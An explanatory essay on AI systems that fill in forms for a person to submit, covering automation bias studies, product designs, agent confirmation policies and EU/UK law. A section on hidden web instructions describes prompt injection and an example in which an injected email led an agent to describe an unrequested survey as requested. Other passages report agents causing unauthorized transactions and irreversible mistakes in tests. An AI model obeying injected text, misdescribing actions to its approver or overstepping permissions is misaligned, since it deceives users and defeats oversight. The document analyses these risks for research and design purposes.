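# AI that fills in the form and a person who submits it: reasons for the design and evidence on human review

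## How AI form filling with a human final click works

In AI form filling, a language model reads source material, such as emails, scans or database records, and proposes values for the fields of a form. Many products leave submission to a person, who checks the values, corrects them where necessary and presses the submit button. This design is used in benefit offices, hospital coding departments and ordinary office software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, places it close to what the review calls "propose-and-verify" work and distinguishes it from work in which a clinician and an AI reach a judgement together.

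A suggestion is a value or text that an AI proposes for a field and that has no effect until a person accepts it. The submission gate is the point at which the software stops and only a person can submit. A product with this gate has a no-auto-submit design. The reviewer is the person who checks the suggestions and decides whether to submit. The design depends on the reviewer noticing when a value is wrong.

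### From a family's documents to a submitted application

For example, a caseworker might be helping a family of five apply for benefits with a 40-field application. The caseworker has the parents' identity cards, a pay slip for each parent, a lease, birth certificates for two children and a hospital letter about a baby born last month. Forty fields is a realistic length. *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set for form-filling software in which forms average from about 7 fields for Australian financial filings to about 89 for American car loan applications.

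The *Form-Filling Assistant* from Nava, a public benefit corporation that works with government agencies, searches databases and benefit portals and completes applications, which caseworkers then review, supplement and submit. About a dozen staff at a children and families commission in Riverside County, California, were piloting it in March 2026, according to *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026), by the news site Route Fifty. Before filling in a form, the assistant scans it and lists the missing information, so that the caseworker can start asking the parents for it straight away.

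Next the software has to match facts to fields. *CRAFT* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a study of spreadsheet forms, defines a filled entry as a label, a value and a target cell. The entry is correct only if both the value and the cell are right, and a field stays empty if the sources don't support a value for it. The cell matters because the software can find the right fact and still enter it in the wrong field. For example, if both parents have a field labelled "Employer", the father's employer may end up in the mother's field. Gu and colleagues describe this kind of error, a correct value under the wrong occurrence of a repeated label, and Toles and colleagues report text entered in a field with a similar name. The employer error is hard to catch in review because the company exists, its name is spelled correctly, and it appears in the family's papers.

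Other values are not stated directly in the documents. For example, the software has to work out the household's monthly income from two pay slips, which may cover different pay periods. This figure takes much more time and effort to check than a surname. The caseworker can check a surname by glancing at an identity card, but to check the income they have to find both pay slips and redo the calculation.

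The form may also change while the software is filling it. *CLAIRE* (2026), a paper on healthcare paperwork, lists safe control of a changing form as a requirement, along with matching by meaning. For example, if answering "yes" to "Does anyone in the household work?" opens the employer fields, a mistaken "no" keeps them hidden, so the reviewer can't check them.

Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* describes an assistant that pauses for confirmation when it is missing information it should not guess, such as a social security number or an income. At the end it shows a summary of the fields that labels the source of each value and explains anything it inferred. The caseworker accepts, edits or rejects the values, adds any that are missing and submits the form. She is responsible for the application, though Nava points out that the client bears the consequences.

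Technically, the software could submit the form itself. In one example in *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate a computer, the user gives permission to submit at the outset. The agent finds that a required comment is missing, asks the user for it and enters the reply word for word. It then submits the form without asking again, so the user never gets a final look at the page.

### Adobe Workfront

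Adobe's work management software, Workfront, is an example of a submission gate. Staff use its forms to send requests to other teams. According to Adobe's *Use AI Form Fill to fill in a request*, the user pastes in an email or uploads documents and clicks a button, and the software suggests entries for the fields. It also consults earlier requests, so if a client is mentioned, it can suggest that client's billing address. It does not overwrite anything the user has already typed, and it skips some kinds of field, such as lookups. The user can accept or reject each suggestion separately, or use the Accept all and Reject all options at the top of the page.

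When the user submits the request, Workfront also automatically accepts every suggestion the user has not reviewed. Adobe's *Auto-complete a request with data from previous requests* describes the same rule for values that come only from old requests. A caseworker using a benefits form built this way could review three suggestions, press submit and accept the rest unseen. Adobe advises users to check the results before submitting. Only a person can send the request, so this is fully a no-auto-submit design, but the click does not show whether anyone read the form.

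The screens may change because Adobe began moving its AI Assistant to a conversational product, CX Enterprise Coworker, in September 2026, according to its *Auto-fill a request using AI*.

### How much of the form the person looks at

Workfront supports two kinds of review. With Accept and Reject, the caseworker decides field by field, which in a 40-field application means dozens of small decisions, each requiring its own check. Strong and colleagues warn that drafting tools can create this kind of verification work, which measures of time saved may miss. With Accept all, she decides on the whole form at once. She also approves the whole form at once with Nava's closing summary, although the source labels help her choose where to spend her time.

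A product can also direct her attention to some fields more than others. LogicGate, a company whose software keeps business records, marks each value its autofill feature produces as High, Medium or Low confidence and adds its reasoning and a citation. A person must review the Low values before accepting them. This saves effort to the extent that the marks match the actual errors, which is somewhat doubtful. "High" means a strong match in the source with clear supporting evidence. The father's employer in the mother's field might well be marked High, since the name does appear on a pay slip.

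Unlike Workfront, LogicGate's product saves values to the record as soon as it generates them, and keeps them in an audit log. The values are therefore not strictly suggestions, because the person corrects a record that already contains them. The software never fills in an electronic signature.

In the most automated design, the software submits the applications, and a person later audits all of them or a sample. A log like LogicGate's lets the auditor see which values came from the AI, and the auditor can work without a family waiting across the desk. But by the time anyone looks, the county may already have turned the family down because of a wrong value.

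### Four outcomes of a review

Suppose the software proposes values for 36 of the 40 fields and leaves four blank. Of the 36 suggestions, 33 are right. The three errors are the misplaced employer, a birth date with the day and month swapped, and a household size of four, which omits the baby mentioned only in the hospital letter. The caseworker corrects the birth date but accepts the employer and the household size. She also replaces the correct rent with the figure she remembers from last year's lease.

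*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) sorts decisions like these into a two-by-two table. Participants in the study checked emissions figures taken from company reports and presented as AI output, but the table suits a benefits application just as well.

| | Suggestion is right (33) | Suggestion is wrong (3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker accepts it** | Right value kept: 32 | Wrong value accepted: 2 |
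| **Caseworker rejects or changes it** | Right value changed: 1 | Wrong value caught: 1 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer recognises as wrong, here 1 of 3. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts, here 2 of 3. These two rates always add up to one. The overcorrection rate is the share of correct suggestions that the reviewer rejects or changes, here 1 of 33, or about 3%.

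Beck and colleagues also compute accuracy, the share of all suggestions that the reviewer handled properly. The caseworker's accuracy is 33 of 36, about 92%, but she would have scored the same by pressing Accept all without reading anything. When most suggestions are right, accuracy is a poor measure of whether anyone is checking them, so the detection rate is more useful.

The table does not show whether the caseworker correctly fixed the errors they caught. They may see that the birth date is wrong and type another wrong one. (In the emissions experiment, some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect.) The table also omits the four blank fields because they had no suggestion to accept or reject, but a blank that should hold a value is still a mistake. Failed corrections and wrongly blank fields both count towards the residual error rate, which is the share of fields that are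 still wrong when the form is submitted.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why a conscientious person would accept a household size of four with the hospital letter in front of her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In form filling, it is the tendency to follow a suggestion without checking it, or to miss what the software did not flag.

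Researchers distinguish between commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a person adopts wrong advice, as the caseworker does with the household size. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the software gave no warning. If the tool flags doubtful fields but not the income field, she may not notice that the total leaves out one of the pay slips. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that alerts prescribers to errors in their orders, found both. Participants acted on false alerts. They also missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to give an alert than in a control condition without the software. The control condition is important because people also overlook errors when they work without software. Omission errors are most likely when the person reviews only the flagged fields.

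Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information on a later judgement, and it can be partial. Imagine that the mother works irregular shifts and that the caseworker, left to herself, would put her monthly income at $2,000. The software suggests $2,600, and she enters $2,300. She has neither accepted the suggestion nor ignored it. A standard measure, the weight of advice, divides the distance she moved by the distance she could have moved:

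weight of advice = (final value − own first estimate) / (suggestion − own first estimate) = (2,300 − 2,000) / (2,600 − 2,000) = 0.5

If $2,000 was right, the two-by-two table counts this as a wrong value caught, even though the form is still wrong. This problem arises with estimates, where a person can settle on a number halfway between two others, but not with fields such as surnames.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias and anchoring separately. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. To measure automation bias, they counted cases in which experts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice, and found a rate of about 7%. To measure anchoring, they modelled the final estimate as a weighted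 average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's, and found that the AI's had nearly as much weight. This is not necessarily a fault, because, as Rosbach and colleagues note, it is generally rational to give independent and well-meant advice about half the weight. Some researchers do not fully separate the two effects and treat anchoring on a machine's output as a facet of automation bias.

Approval fatigue is a decline in attention after many requests for approval, most of them harmless. Nava calls the result "rubber stamping" and limits how often its assistant interrupts for that reason. In a test of approval prompts in a coding tool, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Automation bias doesn't depend on repetition and can occur on the first form of the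 day. Competing work can also reduce attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency sets in when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A caseworker who reviews a form while talking with a family is in roughly that position.

Accepting an error is not always a sign of bias. If a tool copies surnames correctly 999 times in 1,000, it is sensible not to compare each one letter by letter, even though the reviewer will occasionally miss an error. Trust is reasonable, rather than automation bias, when the reviewer relies on the tool for each field only as much as its reliability there justifies, and reconsiders when contrary evidence is at hand. Researchers seldom test for this. Of the 57 studies in the review by Strong and colleagues that measured trust, only 6 measured whether it was well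 placed.

### The cost in oversight quality

The more obvious harm a weak review can do is to let errors pass because a nominal reviewer approved them. The misplaced employer was already in the software's output when the caseworker saw it. Her approval made an unchecked value look checked, so the county office now has less reason to look again.

The other harm is errors that people make only because they saw a wrong suggestion. The caseworker would have read the hospital letter and counted five people if she had worked from the documents alone, but she accepted the four that was already in the box.

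A wrong field can count both as an error the reviewer missed and as an error the AI's suggestion caused, because the two are measured differently. To measure missed errors, a researcher needs to give reviewers forms with known mistakes and count how many remain. To measure errors caused by the suggestions, the researcher also needs to know what people would have entered without them, either from a separate group that fills in the form by hand or from the same people's earlier answers, as in the pathology experiment.

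## Why products leave the submit button to a person

Web designers were making people pause before consequential submissions long before AI filled in any forms. W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008) sets out a rule from the accessibility guidelines of the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes standards for the web. It applies to pages where a user takes on a legal commitment, makes a payment, changes or deletes stored data, or hands in a test. Such a page has to meet at least one of these conditions:

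- the user can reverse the submission;
- the software checks the entries for input errors and lets the user correct them;
- the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising it.

Confirmation is therefore only one way to comply. A benefits office that let families reverse an application for two weeks after sending it would meet the rule without a review page. A software check would also comply, although it would catch only some errors. It would reject a birth date in the future, but would miss 3 July entered as 7 March.

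NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4* gives the criterion's purpose as helping users with disabilities avoid serious consequences from a mistake in an action they cannot reverse. The criterion was written for data that the user had typed. CSUN's *Review and Submit*, a California university's guidance on applying it, gives the example of a student who fills in an appointment form and presses Cancel by accident. When an alert appears, the student easily spots the mistake and clicks "no", because they know what they meant to do. Makers of AI tools have kept the confirmation step, but the person confirming now has to check entries they did not make. A caseworker who finds a household size of four already in the box, for example, has no intention of their own to compare it with.

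### Microsoft's accept button

Microsoft's *Use Copilot's form fill assistance feature in model-driven apps* describes a feature for business software that suggests values for blank fields, using records the user has recently worked with, copied text or images, or an uploaded file. The software saves no suggestion until the user accepts it, and hovering over a field's information icon shows where the suggestion came from. Ignoring a suggestion has the same effect as rejecting it, whereas in Adobe's Workfront, submitting the request accepts every suggestion the user left alone.

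Microsoft tells users in its FAQ on the feature that they are "always required to review suggestions" and must explicitly accept the ones that are accurate and appropriate. The software can enforce the acceptance but not the review. Like Workfront, it has a button that accepts many suggestions at once, in this case all those on the open tab.

Microsoft judges the suggestions by how often users accept them. This works if users accept only correct values. If they stopped checking, the acceptance rate would rise and the suggestions would seem to have improved.

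Microsoft has a similar feature for public websites that fills in fields from an uploaded identity card or invoice. *Announcing Intelligent Forms for Power Pages (preview)* says the feature makes data more accurate by reducing manual errors and typos, and does not mention a review step.

### Submissions that are hard to undo

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains why an agent should stop before certain actions. Operator was an early agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. Buying the wrong shoes would inconvenience the user, so Operator had to ask before completing a purchase. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky even with a confirmation and had Operator refuse it.

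The browser agents of late 2026 follow the same idea but differ in which actions need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser that can, for example, request quotes through businesses' public forms. ChatGPT is supposed to ask before any action that may be difficult to undo or that creates a financial, legal or account commitment, so whether it asks about a particular form depends on how it judges the consequences. In a later version of the page, OpenAI adds that permission to visit a site does not replace approval of an important action there. The browser could not sign in to websites when it launched in July. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that it gained this ability on 25 August, which allowed it to use forms that require a login.

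Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists submitting web forms, sending messages, modifying data and scheduling events among the actions that the agent "aims to ask" the user to review and confirm. For some steps, such as finalising a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account, the agent may hand control back to the user.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* has no general rule for submitting forms. In the newer version of the side panel, Claude by default screens its own actions for safety and interrupts the user only when needed, as part of Anthropic's wider move from prompting users to automated checks. The guide rules out purchases and account creation, but Claude could presumably submit an ordinary enquiry form without anyone looking at it. For work with real consequences, Anthropic advises users to watch closely and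 review what Claude does, or to consider switching to manual approval, where Claude asks before each action.

Because submitting a form is irreversible, there is reason to have a person approve it, even if that person does fairly little checking. The reviewer has to decide whether to send the form now and whether everything on it is right, but the first decision doesn't require checking the fields. A caseworker may be waiting for a newer pay slip, for example. An agent that submitted on its own would take the decision about when to send the form away from her, while a submit button leaves it with her even if she is poor at spotting errors.

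Making a submission final doesn't help the caseworker find a wrong value, and it makes any mistake she misses more serious. If reviewers catch few errors, reversible submission looks better than asking a person to confirm the form. A family could then correct a wrong household size after reading the county's letter, even if the caseworker hadn't noticed it.

### The model may be wrong

Accuracy is probably the first reason most people would give. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 tasks similar to those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed email labels in bulk, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication,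 and ordered the wrong food. A person might catch a wrong recipient, date or food item by reading the entry before submitting it.

OpenAI writes that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. The card does not describe any test in which people answered the prompts. What it does describe is a test on 607 tasks, in which Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. A 90% reduction is plausible only if the user then catches practically every error. If errors are equally common whether or not the agent asks, then:

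share of errors stopped = share of cases in which the agent asks × share of errors the user then catches

At the rate Operator asks, a user who caught every error they were asked about would stop 92% of all errors. A user who caught one in three, like the caseworker in the invented example, would stop about 31%, and only 33% if the agent always asked.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports similar figures for the successor product, ChatGPT agent. The company trained it to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It asked in 91.0% of relevant cases, which the company calls an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were not real ones. Among critical actions, the rate was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions and permission changes.

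These figures measure whether the agent asks, not whether the person's answer is right. An agent could score 100% with a user who approves everything, and all its errors would still go through.

ChatGPT agent also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and bank accounts, in which the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This came closer to checking on the reviewer than a confirmation prompt does, but it established only that someone was there, and that person could still miss a wrong date.

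In OpenAI's newer cloud browser, tasks can continue in the background after the user leaves the conversation, and they pause when ChatGPT needs information or confirmation. The person who returns to approve a form may not have seen how the agent filled it in. Google holds users responsible for its agent's mistakes and calls monitoring the most important protection, but it says on the same page that Gemini Spark, a related assistant, can keep working in a remote browser after the user has closed their device.

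Newer test results suggest that asking for the user's approval matters less when the model is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and other traps. OpenAI ran its models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop for approval. The policy is now on by default. The table shows how often two of the models caused an unwanted outcome.

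| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any unwanted outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorized transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy removed more than half of the older model's unwanted outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. Astra without the policy also did better than Sol with it. These rates come from deliberately difficult tasks, so they don't represent ordinary use. They also measure overstepping, such as paying or disclosing something without permission, not whether the values in a form are correct. For example, a user can authorize a payment that goes to the wrong account.

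The accuracy argument depends almost entirely on the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches, which the makers do not report. If that share is low, most of the errors get through, even if every form goes to a person for approval.

### Facts that only the person has

A form may be wrong even if the software read every document correctly. Suppose the mother told the caseworker this morning that she has lost one of her shifts. The pay slips don't show this yet, so the software's income figure is out of date.

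ChatGPT's cloud browser and Nava's assistant both pause when they need more information. Google asks users to check that auto browse has understood their request, the page and their personal information before it starts a task. OpenAI lists details for users to check before they confirm an action, including the website, recipient, item, date and any change in price.

A list like this works well for shopping and bookings. Someone who asked for a table for four on Friday knows what the booking should contain and has only a few values to compare. But in a 40-field benefits application, most of the values come from a family's papers, so the reviewer can't check them from memory.

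The argument holds only if the person remembers the relevant fact at the right moment. A direct question makes this likely. If the software leaves the income blank and asks whether the pay slips are still current, the caseworker will probably mention the lost shift. If the box already contains a figure with a pay slip cited next to it, she has to think of the objection herself, because the citation is accurate and shows no sign of a problem. A reviewer who catches few errors can still help by answering questions. This favours software that leaves uncertain fields blank and asks about them over software that fills in every field and relies on a final approval.

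### Hidden instructions on a web page

An agent that reads web pages and emails can come across text written to manipulate it, which is called prompt injection. The text may contain instructions to send private documents to a stranger, and Google warns that it might be invisible to the user. Google describes its confirmations as guardrails against "both model mistakes and adversarial input" in a security explanation quoted by the news site 9to5Google.

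A person's approval can stop an attack only if the attack is visible in what they are asked to approve, as it sometimes is. If the agent tries to email the family's birth certificates to an unknown address, a prompt that shows the address gives the caseworker a decent chance of stopping it. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* tells users to stop the task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or requests sensitive information. These signs are easier to notice than a date with the day and month swapped.

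The agent writes the confirmation prompt, and an attack on the agent can affect the wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user told Operator only to check their email, and a message in the inbox instructed it to take a survey. Operator stopped and asked whether to proceed with "a survey that you requested me to complete". OpenAI presents this as a successful defence, and Operator did not go straight to the survey. But the user had not requested the survey, and anyone who trusted the description would have said yes.

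Human review also depends on the agent stopping to ask for it. According to 9to5Google, Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking and medical information, and requires confirmation before the agent opens one. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause". The list works even if an attacker has misled the model, but the pause may depend on that same model. Google Cloud makes a firmer claim to business customers, that Chrome itself enforces human approval before high-stakes actions. Microsoft's form filling has a simpler barrier, since the application does not save a suggestion until a person accepts it.

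A reviewer with a low detection rate may still stop a crude attack, but not reliably. OpenAI calls confirmations and its other measures against mistakes "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems about right. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an additional check that does not depend on the user noticing anything, in which a model reviews important actions involving connected tools before they happen.

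### Consent to sharing data

Even a model that made no mistakes would need permission to share someone's personal information. In 2025, OpenAI identified a risk that ChatGPT agent might enter details the user did not expect to share into an online form. The company tested eight high-risk tasks by hand, and the agent passed all of them. The browser in the current desktop app asks before sharing personal information, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Anthropic requires explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information in every mode, including the one that otherwise skips approvals.

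Of the reasons for leaving submission to a person, consent depends least on careful proofreading. A father can agree to send his pay slip to the county without checking whether the software added up his income correctly. He does need to know what is being sent and to whom, and a click on an unread page is weak evidence that he does. Approval given very early is weak evidence too. When a user starts an auto browse task, Google notes that Gemini will choose which sites to use and may share personal information with them. The user may not yet know which sites those will be, so a later confirmation, before the agent submits a form, has to make the recipient clear.

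Approval at the submit button may also come too late. A web page can read and transmit a field's contents before anyone presses submit, so once the agent has typed a social security number, the site may already have it. Anthropic's rule applies when Claude enters the information, which makes more sense for consent than a check just before submission.

A caseworker in a benefits office handles data that belongs to the family. She can approve its disclosure in the software, but the parents have to agree to it, and her click does not show whether she asked them.

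## What the law expects of the person who signs

In the benefits example, one of the parents signs the family's application, the caseworker checks the fields and submits it, and a county official decides whether the family qualifies. The rules on truthful applications apply mainly to the parent, while most European rules on automated systems apply to the official's decision. Both sets of rules largely leave out the caseworker, whose check the software's design depends on.

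### Signing under penalty of perjury

A person who signs an application attests that its contents are true. In Minnesota, applicants for public assistance, child care programs and food assistance must sign the declaration in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Declaration and Penalty*. The applicant declares "under the penalties of perjury" that the application "has been examined by me" and that, to the best of their knowledge, it is true and correct on every material point. Perjury carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

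The federal rule for food assistance is similar. Its 2018 text, on the US government site GovInfo, requires one adult in the household to certify under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The form must also warn applicants that the authorities may deny benefits if any information is incorrect, and may prosecute anyone who knowingly provides incorrect information.

An honest mistake can therefore cost the family money without being a crime. If the mother signs a form that lists four people because she didn't notice that the baby was missing, she hasn't lied, but the county may pay too little. Under the Minnesota wording, the applicant also declares that they examined the application. A parent who signs without reading it knows that this statement is untrue, even if every field is correct. Prosecution on that ground alone seems unlikely.

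Both texts imply that software cannot attest, though neither says so outright or mentions AI. The signer must be an adult in the household who knows the facts and whom a court can fine or imprison. An agent could type the father's name into the signature box, but if he hadn't agreed to the contents, the form would contain only a false record of an attestation. LogicGate's rule that its software never fills in a signature makes sense for this reason. Judges have similarly held lawyers responsible for filings they signed that contained citations invented by AI.

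The parents are also better placed than the caseworker to catch some errors. The father would probably notice his own employer listed in his wife's field, and both parents know how many children they have, though neither is likely to redo the income calculation. If the product has the caseworker review the form and then hand the parents a tablet to sign, it makes little use of what they know.

### When a score is already the decision

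Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. (The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. The wording here is the one in force in 2023.)

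Suppose the family lives in Germany. Article 22 doesn't prevent software from filling in their application, because a value in a draft form has no legal effect. It applies if the benefits office lets software refuse their claim with no official involved. The office could try to avoid the rule by having an official approve each refusal, but it is unclear how much the official would have to do.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, deals with a closely related problem. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights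 as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 still covered the score. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score had a significant effect on the applicant. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, and Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. If the score fell outside Article 22, the Court of Justice noted, people in OQ's position might not get an explanation from anyone, because the scoring company would not have to give one and the bank generally doesn't have the information.

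This matters for human review because the court considered what lenders did with the scores, not whether they were free to ignore them. A benefits official who refuses nearly every claim that the software marks as ineligible might be in a similar position to those lenders. But it's unclear how far the judgment extends. The scores came from a separate company whose method the lender could not explain, and an office that runs its own software has less excuse for not explaining it. The scores were also predictions about people, and an official who relies on the software for birth dates has not handed over a decision in the same sense, even if one wrong date leads to a refusal.

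How often officials follow the software also doesn't reliably show how involved they are, for the same reason that Microsoft's acceptance rates don't reliably show accuracy.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the software as well as the decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", a term used in the article.

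Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. The article does not set a minimum detection rate or require a test of whether overseers catch errors, although a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if they catch almost none. A 2025 paper, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The organisation that uses the system largely controls the context. For example, an official who has to finish 60 applications by five o'clock may know all about automation bias and still miss the baby mentioned in the hospital letter.

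The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article does not require this for benefits.

Whether a benefits tool counts as high-risk depends on who uses it and what for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, are meant to use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. One example is software that assesses a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. This software is high-risk even though it only recommends, so Article 14 still applies when an official gives the final approval.

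A tool that a family or a charity uses to complete an application would normally fall outside this category, because it doesn't evaluate eligibility on an authority's behalf. An official's tool that copies facts into a case file is harder to classify. The Act exempts some preparatory and narrow procedural tasks, and the European Commission gives examples from employment. Software that compiles attendance records for managers is exempt if it makes no judgements about the employees. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications listed by a recruiter is also exempt, but one that works out the qualifications itself is not. By analogy, copying birth dates from certificates would probably be exempt, and deciding whether a family's income is below the limit would not. It is less clear whether calculating monthly income from two pay slips would be exempt.

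Article 14 does not apply to any of these systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for benefits tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An authority that starts using an eligibility tool now could run it for more than three years before Article 14 applies. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

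### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with a new rule, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can specify cases that do or do not qualify. The UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

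Like the GDPR, this rule applies to significant decisions about people, not to preparing a form. It is more permissive than the rule it replaced. A council may generally let software decide a claim if the council informs the applicant and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data. The hospital letter about the baby probably counts, so a council that let software base a decision partly on it would need, for example, a law authorising the decision and a substantial public interest.

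The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A submission gate always provides that opportunity, so it would pass this test even if the reviewer pressed Accept all on every form. The same reviewer would probably not count as meaningfully involved under the general test.

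An organisation can also gain from having a reviewer whose involvement counts under this Act, because the decision is then no longer solely automated and the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply. If the reviewer in fact catches very little, the applicant may have fewer rights under the Act than if the software had decided alone, though they could still use the ordinary benefits appeals process.

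### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. The argument goes roughly like this:

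1. When an automated system fails, investigators and the public tend to blame the person closest to the failure.
2. That person often had limited control, because others designed the system and decided what the operator would see and do.
3. Blame should reflect how much control a person had.
4. The operator therefore takes blame that belongs at least partly to others, who have less reason to fix the system.

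One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed whether the system had signaled a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. The operators thought the valve was closed when it was stuck open.

For form filling, the second premise is the doubtful one. The caseworker has more control than a plant operator in an emergency, since she can open the hospital letter and count the children. If she has time to do that and the authority to delay the form, it's fair to hold her partly responsible when the baby is left off it. But Elish's description fits her well if her office expects her to get through forty fields in two minutes.

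It may fit the parent even better. The parent didn't choose the software and may not read the form's language easily, yet any mistake the software makes becomes part of the parent's sworn statement. The words "to the best of my knowledge" offer some protection from a criminal charge, but the parent can still lose the benefits.

### Oversight that people cannot do

Ben Green has a broader objection to making human review a legal requirement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued, in outline:

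1. Governments justify using algorithms in important decisions by promising that a person will oversee them.
2. This protects the public only if people can recognise when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice and sometimes override good advice.
4. Oversight rules therefore make flawed systems seem acceptable without making them safe, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

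The argument also applies when the law requires "meaningful" review, because a conscientious official with plenty of time may still miss errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, subject to public review, before it puts the system into use. Article 14 does not require that evidence.

Measured detection rates for AI-filled values are direct evidence on the third premise. Even if the premise holds, the conclusion depends on what the agency would have done without the oversight rule. If it would have kept its manual process, it has used the reviewer as an excuse to adopt a flawed tool. If it would have automated the decision anyway, it has added a weak check, which is probably better than none if nobody relaxes other safeguards because of it.

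### Being able to question someone

The best replies to Elish and Green hold even if the reviewer is bad at finding errors. One is that a named person can be made to answer questions. OQ could not find out from SCHUFA why her score was low, and a bank clerk could not have told her. An official who has to defend a refusal needs to be able to give reasons. If she can say only that the software recommended it, her answer at least shows the family and a court that nobody reviewed the claim.

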